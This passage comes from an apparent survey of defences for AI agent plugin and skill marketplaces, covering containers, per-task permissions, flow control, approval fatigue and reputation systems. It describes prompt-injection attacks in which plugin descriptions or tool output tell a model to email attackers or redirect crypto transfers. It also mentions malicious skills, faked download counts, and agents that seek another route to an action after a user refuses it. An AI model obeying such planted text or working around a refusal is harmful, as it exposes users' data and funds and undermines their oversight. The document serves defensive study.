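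A marketplace can let urgent repairs skip the wait once a reviewer has compared the new version with the old one. The publisher's word alone shouldn't be enough, because an attacker would label every malicious update urgent. Pins also need an exception for approved versions that a reviewer later finds to be malicious, because a pin would otherwise keep users on them indefinitely. The marketplace should publish the hashes of withdrawn versions, and hosts should check that list before they run a plugin. In the skills.sh case, hosts could have used such a list to disable the installed copies that Vercel and GitHub had no way to delete.

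## Limiting what an installed plugin can do

Some malicious plugins will pass review, and some harmless ones will become malicious afterwards. A host that restricts all its plugins limits the damage any of them can do, so it doesn't have to work out which ones are malicious.

The host can limit an installed plugin in three ways. Process isolation restricts the files, network addresses and programs that the plugin's own code can reach. Permissions restrict the tool calls the model can make. Flow control restricts the data and instructions that can pass from one plugin to another through the model.

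Suppose the analyst has a weather plugin and an email plugin, and asks her assistant to email tomorrow's forecast to her colleague Sam. The email plugin works as advertised, but the weather plugin's publisher is dishonest. The table shows how each kind of limit would affect five attacks.

| Attack through the weather plugin | Process isolation | Permissions set for this task | Flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
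| Its code reads her SSH key and sends it to the attacker | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Its text tells the model to email the attacker | No effect | Stops it, if only Sam may receive email | Stops it, if text from the weather plugin can't affect the recipient |
| Its text tells the model to include her recent emails in the weather request | No effect | Stops it, if the request may contain only a place and a date | Stops it, if email data can't go to the weather plugin |
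| Its forecast contains a link to a fake login page | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if the forecast must fit a fixed format |
| Its forecast is wrong | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Isolating the plugin's process

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) puts each local MCP server in a container, a closed environment with its own view of the files and the network. Each server comes with a manifest listing the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the user first runs the server, she turns these into specific permissions, such as access to one folder or one web address, and the container blocks everything else. The analyst's weather plugin would get a connection to its forecast service but no access to her files, so its code couldn't read her SSH key.

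Bühler and colleagues tested the container on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks in eight of them, including a weather server that secretly changed the address it contacted, and some of the attacks in a ninth. The container added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each later operation.

Bühler and colleagues had language models draft manifests for 296 popular servers. The servers' developers accepted 17 drafts and rejected 4, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%, but most of the 96 developers contacted never replied. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the model's draft matched exactly for 28 of them. Most of the errors left out a capability that the server needed, which would break a legitimate plugin but wouldn't endanger its user.

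The container downloads and installs the server's package before it closes the network, so hostile code that runs during installation would have an open connection, though it would already be inside the container.

Isolation did nothing to stop a shadowing attack by a server that reported the time. Its description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which a different plugin handled, to an address listed there. The container had nothing to block, because the time server only reported the time and the wallet plugin made the kind of transfer it was designed to make.

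Isolation also can't protect data that the model sends to the plugin. The weather plugin has to contact its forecast service, which its publisher may run. If the model puts the text of an email into a weather request, the firewall will let the request through, and the publisher could then read the email. When a server runs entirely on the publisher's machines, the user has no process to isolate. Such a server can't read her files directly, but it still receives whatever the model sends and can return hostile text.

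### Permissions for each plugin and each task

The simplest permissions resemble those on a phone, where an app keeps its access to the camera or contacts until the user withdraws it. An email plugin needs permission to send email, but if that permission covers every recipient, the plugin can also send email to an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents that found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

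*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets new permissions for each task. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. For the analyst's request, one rule would allow email only to Sam. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules and blocks any they don't allow.

Many tasks need more permissions as they go along. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules let the agent search only for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of the user's recent emails to the chat service Slack, so the agent then needs access to those emails and to Slack. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and it reaches the agent as email text, just as Alice's legitimate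 request did.

Progent deals with this by treating every increase in permissions as suspect. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that the current rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

meaning that they allow nothing the old ones didn't. Anything else needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, makes the comparison, so hostile text can't talk it into a different answer. The text may still fool the model that writes the rules, but then the new rules would include permission to send email, and the user would have to approve that.

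On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests used GPT-4o and assumed a user who approved every increase in permissions. The rules written at the start of the task were enough to reduce the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on anyone's later decisions. With a security-conscious reviewer, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval.

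The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues report no delay, although writing and updating the rules takes extra calls to a language model. Completion rates under attack are harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's hostile text replaces information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill, so the agent would fail those tasks even with a perfect defence.

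These results may not hold for hostile plugins. The attacks came through data that tools returned, such as emails and web pages, and Shi and colleagues assumed that the model writing the first rules saw only trustworthy text. But that model also reads the tools' definitions. If the weather plugin's description claims that every forecast must also go to a "delivery address", the first rules might allow email to that address. The user would then not be asked to approve the email, because the rules would already allow it. Shi and colleagues did not test this case, which matters most for a marketplace.

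Most of the ASB failures involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate tool, as in misbinding. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks because a person can specify which tool she trusts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues, however, that people also make mistakes writing such rules, and that limits on tool calls don't protect the text that the model writes for the user. Such limits would not protect the analyst from a false forecast.

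### Skills that act with the agent's own access

A host can put an MCP server in a container, but a skill is mostly text that the agent follows using its own tools and credentials. A container around the whole agent would protect the rest of the computer, but a hostile skill could still misuse anything inside it, including files the user provided for other work.

In at least one major agent, a skill's `allowed-tools` field removes confirmation prompts for the listed tools but leaves the agent free to call all the others, even though the field looks like a list of permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* found that only 770 of 6,061 listings declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than the skill could do. The share of incomplete declarations was 88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp. Skill authors lose nothing by leaving a tool out, whereas phone apps tend to ask for more permissions than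 they need because the phone blocks any they didn't request.

Half of the listings in the same study showed signs that they could run shell commands. Permission to run any command makes narrower permissions almost meaningless, because a command can itself read a file or open a connection.

*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes permissions for skills, modelled on Android's. Each skill declares what it needs, and software checks its actions as they happen. The permissions also cover what a skill can add to the model's context, which phone permissions didn't need to cover. *SkillScope* (2026) limits a skill's access to what the current task requires. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), a skill needs an explicit grant to use a file or connection, even if it can detect that the file or connection exists.

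To enforce any of these rules, the host has to know which skill caused an action. This is easy when the action comes from a script in the skill's folder, but much harder when the agent has read three skills and then deletes a file with its own tools. Updates are another problem, because a new version could inherit the access a user granted to the old one. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) addresses this by tying each permission to the exact version of a skill and of everything it depends on.

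### Controlling what passes between plugins

Plugins connected to the same model share its context even if their code runs in separate containers. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines two properties that a host would need to keep them apart. The first concerns data. If $\ell(d)$ is the sensitivity of some data $d$ and $\ell(\mathcal{D}_j)$ is the highest sensitivity that the receiving plugin may handle, the basic condition is

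$$\ell(d) \sqsubseteq \ell(\mathcal{D}_j)$$

so the analyst's private emails can't go to a weather plugin cleared only for public data. The second property concerns instructions. What the model learns from one server must not change how it uses another unless somebody has authorised that influence. A host with this property would stop the weather plugin's text from choosing who gets the email.

Current agents often fail the first condition. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models, each connected to several servers, and found that data spread in violation of policy at rates of 11.5% to 41.3%. The rate varied more with how the data spread than with which model was used. Instructions in the prompt lowered it to as little as 0.3%, though the benefit depended on the model. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, software that tracked sensitive data between tools also reduced the spread.

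In an early design, *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gave each plugin, or app, its own instance of GPT-4 and its own memory. Apps could communicate only through a central hub, which accepted messages in a fixed format and asked for the user's consent. The hub also planned each task from the user's request and showed a warning when an app requested something outside that plan. In one demonstration, a ride-hailing app instructed the model to add $10 to each of a rival app's fares. The attack worked when the two apps shared a model but failed when each had its own.

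Wu and colleagues then tested 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission prompt, and each prompt included a warning. The success rate with isolation would depend on how many users ignored the warning, which the study didn't measure.

The isolated system completed the same share of tasks as the shared one, but it was slower.

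| Type of request | Number of requests | Average time, shared model | Average time, isolated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that isolation added less than 30% to the response time for three-quarters of the requests. But about two in five requests used no app at all, and those that used several took roughly twice as long. The times also exclude any wait for a human decision, because the test approved every prompt automatically. In a sample of the requests, isolation cost 1.85 times as much. Newer models are faster and cheaper, so the absolute figures are out of date, but each plugin would still need its own calls to a model.

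CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses two models regardless of the number of plugins. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program that calls the tools. A second model extracts the information the program needs from what the tools return. For the analyst's request, the program would get the forecast and send it to Sam. Hostile text in the forecast might change the body of the email, but it couldn't change the recipient, because the planning model chose Sam before either model read the forecast.

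According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was far more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or removing tools the task didn't need, and completed only modestly fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues object that developers have to change an agent's internal design to use CaMeL, whereas Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools.

CaMeL could share Progent's weakness against hostile plugins. Its planning model needs a description of each tool, and if the publisher supplies it, a poisoned description could influence the program from the start. Descriptions generated from a plugin's code, as in the TRUSTDESC proposal, would remove part of that risk.

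### When users approve everything

IsolateGPT and Progent's approval setting leave the hardest decisions to the user, who may not read the question. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) recruited 16 AI agent users for a study of ConLeash, a permission system. Three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, a pattern researchers call approval fatigue.

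*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

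*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of checking each step, so automatic approval isn't necessarily careless. Supervising this way could suit a long coding task, where a mistake is often reversible, but interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

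*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) makes a similar point about software practitioners, whose repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. It also notes that an agent usually looks for another way to finish its task after a refusal. If the analyst refuses a command that would upload a file, the agent may propose another that does the same, so she needs to be able to refuse the upload itself.

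Better permission prompts are possible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in current products show a command on a single line, while some designs explain why an action is risky or ask the user to approve a whole plan. With ConLeash, people granted permissions of limited scope 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tied each approval to the exact effect of an action. Agents completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. A person could plausibly read that many, but the test used simulated approvers, so it doesn't show that people would.

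A host can also use another model to screen requests and show the user only the risky ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a benchmark in which automated systems missed some unauthorised actions when the user's instructions were ambiguous. The screening model may also read text from the plugin whose action it is judging, as a marketplace's reviewer does.

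### Should containment come before review?

The security company CertiK argues that marketplaces wrongly prioritize review over containment. U.Today reports that CertiK's researchers showed how a skill with small code changes could pass ClawHub's review and still run any command on the user's computer. An attacker can keep making such changes until a scanner finds nothing. CertiK therefore wants platforms to run third-party skills in sandboxes by default, enforce separate permissions for each skill, and treat review as an imperfect filter. A container that blocks access to SSH keys protects them equally well from code that no scanner has seen before.

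The main objection to limiting plugins is that useful ones need access to networks, settings and files. Of the 296 popular servers that Bühler and colleagues analysed, 83% needed outgoing network connections, 80% read environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys), 74% read files, and about half wrote files. Granting only narrow access, such as to one folder and one network address, removes much of the danger, but a plugin that sends private files to an online service as part of its job can still leak them.

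A plugin can do harm using only the actions it is allowed to take. The postmark-mcp server, for example, stole email while doing what its users had installed it to do. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that divided a large payment into small ones succeeded every time, because each payment was below the amount that needed approval. A limit on the total stopped the attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing users how a request connects with earlier actions, so that they can judge the combined effect. Both remedies depend on somebody anticipating which totals or combinations would be harmful.

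Narrow permissions are harder to write for open-ended tasks. The host can identify the recipient from a request to email Sam, but "deal with my inbox" could require the agent to reply to anyone, open any attachment and follow instructions from people the user trusts. If the host allows all of this in advance, the permissions restrict little, and if it asks the user to approve every step, the user may stop reading the prompts. For such a task, CaMeL's planning model would have to write its program before it had access to the requests in the emails.

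The objection is much weaker for plugins with simple jobs. A calculator doesn't need the network, and a weather plugin doesn't need private files. Attackers have disguised malware as both kinds of plugin on ClawHub, and a container could have blocked the harmful code if it had isolated the skills' scripts from the rest of the agent's session. For local MCP servers, isolation adds less than half a second at startup, so a host has little reason to wait for better scanners before making it the default. Per-task permissions and information-flow control take more work, and the large tests of Progent and CaMeL didn't involve plugins with hostile descriptions.

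Containment also would not have stopped the ClawHavoc skills that told Mac users to paste a command into the Terminal as a supposed prerequisite. Users who did so ran the malware themselves, outside any container the host had set up and without a tool call that the host could block. A reviewer who read these instructions could have stopped the attack before users saw them.

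## Reputation systems for plugins and their publishers

A container can keep the analyst's email plugin away from her SSH keys, but it can't keep the plugin away from her email, which the plugin needs to work. Whether the plugin misuses that access depends on its publisher, and the publisher's past behaviour is often the best guide. A reputation system collects records of this behaviour and shows them to users, hosts or models.

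Reputation records add evidence from real use to vetting. A trial run in a sandbox lasts a few minutes, while thousands of people may use a plugin for months on real data. The records also give publishers a reason to stay honest after the review, because cheating current users may drive away future ones. Neither benefit holds if the records are false or describe something other than what the user is about to run.

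### Why good publishers need a track record

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars to AI agents and MCP tools. A "lemon" is a bad car that looks like a good one. Buyers who can't tell the two apart will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Average quality then falls, and the price falls with it.

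A tool's schema specifies which arguments to send, but it has no field for how often the result is right. A publisher who invests in accuracy therefore has the same kind of listing as one who doesn't, and gets no more calls. Many plugins are free, so the part of the argument about prices doesn't directly apply. But publishers still compete for calls, and in Wang's experiments a single superlative attracted about as many calls as a checkable specification.

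Economists have three remedies for this problem, and Mittal proposes all of them for agents. A publisher can supply evidence that is hard to fake, such as a test result that anyone can reproduce. A caller can send a task whose answer it already knows before trusting the tool with a real one. Callers can also keep a record of how earlier calls turned out. Mittal's paper is theoretical and has no new measurements, so it doesn't show how much any of these would help.

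### Versions, plugins and publishers

A rating is evidence about the version the rater used. The 15 ordinary versions of postmark-mcp may have deserved any good ratings they got, but those ratings were not evidence about the next version, which copied users' emails to the publisher. A marketplace should therefore store each rating with the hash of the version it describes, and show how many ratings the current version has.

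Mittal would go further and disregard the earlier evidence after any version change until someone rechecks the plugin. That seems too strict for a spelling correction. It also can't work for a server on the publisher's own machines unless the publisher discloses the change.

A plugin's record across versions shows how often its releases broke something and how quickly the publisher fixed it. The publisher's record covers all of its plugins, so it helps users judge a new plugin that has no record of its own. It also lets a marketplace act on many plugins at once. When one skill from hightower6eu turned out to be malicious, the other 353 that the account had just released deserved immediate suspicion.

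An attacker who takes over an account also gains these wider records. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that someone who takes over a trusted skill inherits both its reputation and its installed base. A marketplace can limit the damage by giving the old record less weight when the owner changes or an unfamiliar login key appears.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work an agent does. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. A newer agent has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single combined score would probably give the next security audit to the first agent. Chishti and colleagues would count only the audits, and would give an expert's review more weight than an automated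 check. They haven't tested the design, but separate records make sense for plugins too, because a weather plugin can have an excellent record for accurate forecasts and none for handling private data.

### What downloads and stars measure

Most marketplaces show a simple popularity count instead of a rating. ClawHub shows downloads, while skillsmp shows GitHub stars, which users add to projects to bookmark them. *Beyond Maliciousness* analysed popularity separately on the two marketplaces because downloads and stars measure different things.

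Neither download counts nor stars measure safety. People download a skill before they know whether it works, and the count doesn't fall when they delete it. Many people star a project to find it again later. Stars can also belong to a whole collection, so a new skill added to a popular collection appears next to stars that people gave before it was there.

Meller (2026), who works for the password manager company 1Password, reported in *From magic to malware* on February 2 that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time was malware. *1Password warns*, by Messina, quotes the report's description of a Twitter skill with a normal-looking overview. The skill's first step introduced a "required dependency" called `openclaw-core`, with installation links that led to malicious sites. ClawHavoc used the same false prerequisite. The quoted passage doesn't establish how many of the downloads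 came from real people, but a user who sorted by popularity would have found the malware first either way.

A few days earlier, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had shown that the download count was easy to fake. His skill "What Would Elon Do?" promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, but displayed a harmless message saying he had compromised their computer. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he wrote a script that added 4,000 downloads. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, he said the marketplace did not limit repeated requests or check for repeat downloads by the same person.

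Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for Cisco, describe a skill that reached first place in the ranking and had the same name as O'Reilly's demonstration. *Over 1,100 Malicious Skills Found on OpenClaw Marketplace* (Verma, 2026) lists that skill among real attacks. It was almost certainly the demonstration itself, so it shouldn't count as a second case of malware at the top of the ranking.

A marketplace can make download counts harder to inflate, but it has to protect every way of increasing them. In *Hijacking trust*, the security company Silverfort describes another flaw in ClawHub. By then, ClawHub's ordinary download route limited requests and ignored repeats. But VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* explains that anyone could skip those checks by directly calling the function that increased the counter.

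Real attackers benefited from high download counts too. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* found almost 7,000 downloads for hightower6eu's skills, some of which were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites the security company Mitiga for campaigns in which automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and wrote favourable reviews. These campaigns probably led to some genuine installs, because users and automated installers prefer the highest-ranked skills. So even a count of only genuine downloads may be partly the result of earlier fake ones.

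### A simple rating and how to fake it

Ratings after use are better evidence than downloads, because the rater has at least tried the plugin. A simple way to turn them into a score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{good} + 1}{\text{good} + \text{bad} + 2}$$

The added numbers act like one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. An unrated plugin therefore scores 0.5, and a plugin with a single good rating scores 0.67 instead of 1. A plugin with 40 good ratings and 2 bad ones scores 41/44, or 0.93.

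Suppose a malicious publisher lists a new plugin and adds 200 fake good ratings. The plugin scores 201/202, or 0.995. Even 13 would be enough to overtake the honest plugin. The formula summarises independent, sincere ratings reasonably well, but no change to the arithmetic can identify which ratings are independent and sincere.

Fake ratings come from Sybil identities, which are many fake accounts controlled by one party. John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He argued that without a central authority to vouch that accounts belong to different people, one party can practically always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources. A marketplace can act as that authority, but many check very little because every check also deters honest users. In January, ClawHub required a GitHub account at least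 one week old, so an attacker could create hundreds of accounts at once and use them all a week later.

### Ratings on a public registry

The best data on rating systems open to anyone come from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. A registered agent can offer an MCP server, so the registry works much like a plugin marketplace with no operator. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in late January to May 13, 2026. There were about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

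The standard has an optional field where a rater can point to a payment or a completed task. Raters pointed to neither in 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. A missing reference doesn't prove that the rater never used the agent, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at raters' payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of those raters had ever made the kind of transfer customers normally use to pay agents.

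The registry averages ratings, and most agents have very few. If an agent has $n$ ratings with mean $m$, the number of top ratings needed to lift its mean to a threshold $\tau$ is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{v_{\max} - \tau} \right\rceil$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest rating allowed and the brackets mean rounding up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one rating of 100 to reach 90. With 100 ratings at the same average it would need 50.

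Xiong and colleagues applied this to the ratings that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent could pass 90 with one extra rating. The median fee for submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Even 50 ratings would cost only $2.75 on Ethereum, so a larger number of honest ratings slows the attack but doesn't make it expensive.

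The registry doesn't enforce a scale, so an attacker can cancel out many ratings with a single extreme one. The most rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought the mean down to zero. Honest raters can also make scores misleading by using different scales for the same label. Some "review" ratings run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a perfect 5 can look like a very low score.

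An agent's registered owner and operators may not rate it, but an owner can get around this rule by sending a little money to a new account and rating from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of raters whose first money came from the same source, and flagged 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, since two strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange. The flagged accounts also behaved suspiciously in other ways, with the largest groups going through long lists of agents and leaving the same scores and labels. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

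The median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments, though even that was 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The small sums at stake may partly explain why so few customers left serious ratings.

Xiong and colleagues recommend some straightforward fixes, such as enforcing a rating scale and limiting how often one account can rate the same agent. One account on Base had rated a single agent 1,181 times. They also suggest replacing the mean with a median or trimmed mean, which one extreme value can't control. To control a median, an attacker has to supply about half the ratings, but the average rated agent on Ethereum has only two, so three fake ones would form a majority. Requiring proof of a transaction would protect ratings better, though an attacker can pay their own agent and get the money back.

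### Trust that starts with someone you know

Another approach is to count a rating only as far as the user has some reason to trust the rater. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives each account a score that depends on the scores of the accounts that rate it well:

$$\mathbf{t} = (1-\alpha)\,C^{\top}\mathbf{t} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}$$

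Here $\mathbf{t}$ is the list of every account's trust score. Each entry $c_{ij}$ of the table $C$ is the share of account $i$'s good ratings that goes to account $j$. The operator trusts the accounts in $\mathbf{u}$ from the start, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that list.

A thousand fake accounts that rate only one another get nothing, because no trust reaches them. But if genuine accounts pass them trust $x$, perhaps after the fake accounts provide some honest service, they can circulate it among themselves until their total reaches $(1-\alpha)x/\alpha$, which is $4x$ if $\alpha$ is 0.2. Adding more fake accounts doesn't raise this total.

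Flow-limited trust removes this multiplication. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, apply it to payments that software agents make automatically for online services through a system called x402. Their researchers work for Circle, which issues the digital currency that most of these payments use. They treat each payment record as a pipe whose width is the number of dollars paid. To score a provider that a buyer has never used, Anduin traces routes through other customers:

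1. The buyer has paid a provider it already knows.
2. Another buyer has paid that same provider.
3. This other buyer has also paid the new provider.

The score is the largest amount that could flow from the buyer to the new provider through all such routes at once. An attacker can create fake buyers and have them pay its own service any amount, losing only the transaction fees. But to connect them to a real buyer, the fake buyers must also pay a provider that the real buyer uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If the attacker spends $m$ dollars this way, its score for that buyer can't exceed $m$, however many accounts it creates.

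Anduin has three versions. Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4, and two other customers have paid both that provider and a new one. The first customer paid each provider $8, and the second paid each $1. The basic version gives the new provider a score of 4, because the buyer's $4 limits the total. The summed version uses the buyer's $4 afresh for each customer and gets 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified version pools the two copies of the $4 and lets the bigger spender use all $8, for a score of 8. The summed and amplified versions separate candidates that would otherwise tie, and the limit of $m$ applies to all three versions.

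Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They calculated scores from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid next. The test could use only 813 buyers, because few of the others returned and tried an established provider they hadn't used before. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own service first on all 813 buyers' lists.

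| How the list ranks providers | Buyer's real next choice came first | Cost to come first for all buyers | Cost to reach the top 25 for all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money spent by similar customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of similar customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, basic | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
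| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version predicted choices about as well as counting similar customers, the standard method in recommendation systems, but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. Ranking by number of customers looks very secure in the third column only because the leading provider had so many customers that catching up would be expensive. An attacker could reach the top 25 for $310.

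These costs are for deceiving every buyer. An attacker would need $291 to rank first for the largest buyer alone, who had spent $12,612. That is a much stronger deterrent than the $1.86 needed under the standard method, but it won't discourage anyone who expects to steal more than $291.

The guarantee also assumes that the providers a buyer already uses are honest and that no honest customer has paid the attacker's service. A publisher who does good work for a year and then turns malicious breaks the second assumption, since its customers, payments and score are all real. The accuracy test measured which provider buyers chose, and buyers may choose a dishonest one. A free plugin leaves no payments to trace. A marketplace could use installs instead, but an attacker can produce those for free, and only money the attacker can't get back limits manipulation.

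*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow to limit losses instead of ranking providers. Each participant states how much it will risk on another, and a payment goes through only if the routes between payer and receiver have enough unused trust. If honest participants have extended $10 of trust along each of two connections to an attacker's accounts, those participants can have at most $20 at risk at any time, however many accounts the attacker runs. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Approving a common payment cost $0.04 to $0.21, which is hard to justify when the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent.

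### When betrayal does not pay

A publisher that has earned its reputation honestly may still be tempted to abuse it. Whether it does depends on what it would gain, what it would lose and how easily it could start again. A simple calculation combines these factors.

Let $V$ be the value of the publisher's present identity, meaning all the future business it can expect under that name. By betraying its users it gains $G$ at once. With probability $1-p$ nobody finds out, and it keeps $V$ as well. With probability $p$ the marketplace detects the betrayal, closes the account and keeps the publisher's deposit $S$. The publisher then pays $c$ for a new identity worth $V_0$. A publisher who cares only about money will stay honest if

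$$V \ge G + (1-p)V + p(V_0 - c - S)$$

which simplifies to

$$G \le p(V - V_0 + c + S)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $V$ = $10,000, $V_0$ = $8,000, $c$ = $10 and $p$ = 0.5, with no deposit. The right-hand side is 0.5 × $2,010, so the threat of losing its reputation deters the publisher only from gains of up to $1,005. To deter a theft of $50,000, the marketplace would have to hold a deposit of $97,990. The table changes one thing at a time.

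| Situation | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| As above, no deposit | $1,005 |
| Chance of detection falls to 0.1 | $201 |
| Fake ratings make a new identity worth as much as the old one | $5 |
| The publisher can never come back | $5,000 |
| Deposit of $97,990 | $50,000 |

Fake ratings mislead users. They also weaken bans, because a publisher who can buy a new reputation for a few cents loses almost nothing when banned. Verified identity strengthens bans by making it harder for a publisher to return under a new name.

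A publisher whose whole business is worth $10,000 can't afford a deposit of nearly $98,000. Even one who could borrow the money at 5% would pay about $4,900 a year in interest. The marketplace also has to hold a deposit for longer than it takes to discover a theft. The malicious skills on skills.sh were online for 22 days, so a marketplace that refunded deposits after a week would have returned the money before anyone noticed.

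Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse the same choice in more detail. In their model the gain from betrayal isn't fixed. Reputation brings in business $v$, and a dishonest agent can steal a share $\theta$ of it, so a better reputation makes both honesty and theft more profitable. The deposit is a share $\kappa^S$ of the same business. If the agent thinks only about the current period, theft can pay for an agent with the best possible reputation whenever the deposit is at or below

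$$\bar\kappa^S = \frac{\theta - f - \kappa^R / v_{\max}}{1-a}$$

where $f$ is the fee that an honest agent earns per dollar of business, $\kappa^R$ is the cost of starting again, $v_{\max}$ is the business that the best reputation brings, and $a$ is the cost of tying up a dollar. Suppose an agent could steal half of what passes through it, earns a 5% fee, pays 2% on its deposit and can restart for almost nothing. The threshold is then 46% of its business. A deposit that grows with the business suits plugins better than a flat fee, which would be too high for a hobbyist and too low for a popular email plugin.

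Gatta and colleagues' equations treat the loss of reputation after a theft as certain, which corresponds to setting $p$ to 1 in the simpler condition. This is too optimistic for plugins whose thefts are hard to detect. But the equations include the cost of the deposit to honest publishers, which the simpler condition leaves out. They also distinguish a cheat who keeps the old account with a lower score from one who has to start again. Lowering the score is a weaker punishment because the old account keeps its long history.

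Mittal's condition has the same general form as both of these. False claims become unprofitable when sustaining them through tests and repeated dealings costs more than the one-time gain. All three conditions depend on similar factors, but a marketplace setting a deposit would still have to make its own estimates of the gain, the value of a new identity and the chance of detection.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined the underlying problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If anyone can come back under a new name, a community can't treat a known cheat any worse than it treats a stranger. It can deter cheating only by treating all strangers badly until they prove themselves.

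### Theft that the rater never notices

All of this depends on somebody discovering that a plugin is malicious, but ratings from ordinary users mostly show whether it works. Users of postmark-mcp saw their emails arrive and had no reason to complain. Suppose 1,000 people rate a plugin that steals from all of them, and only the 1% who notice give it a bad rating. With 990 good ratings and 10 bad ones, it scores 0.989, well above the honest plugin with 40 good ratings and 2 bad ones.

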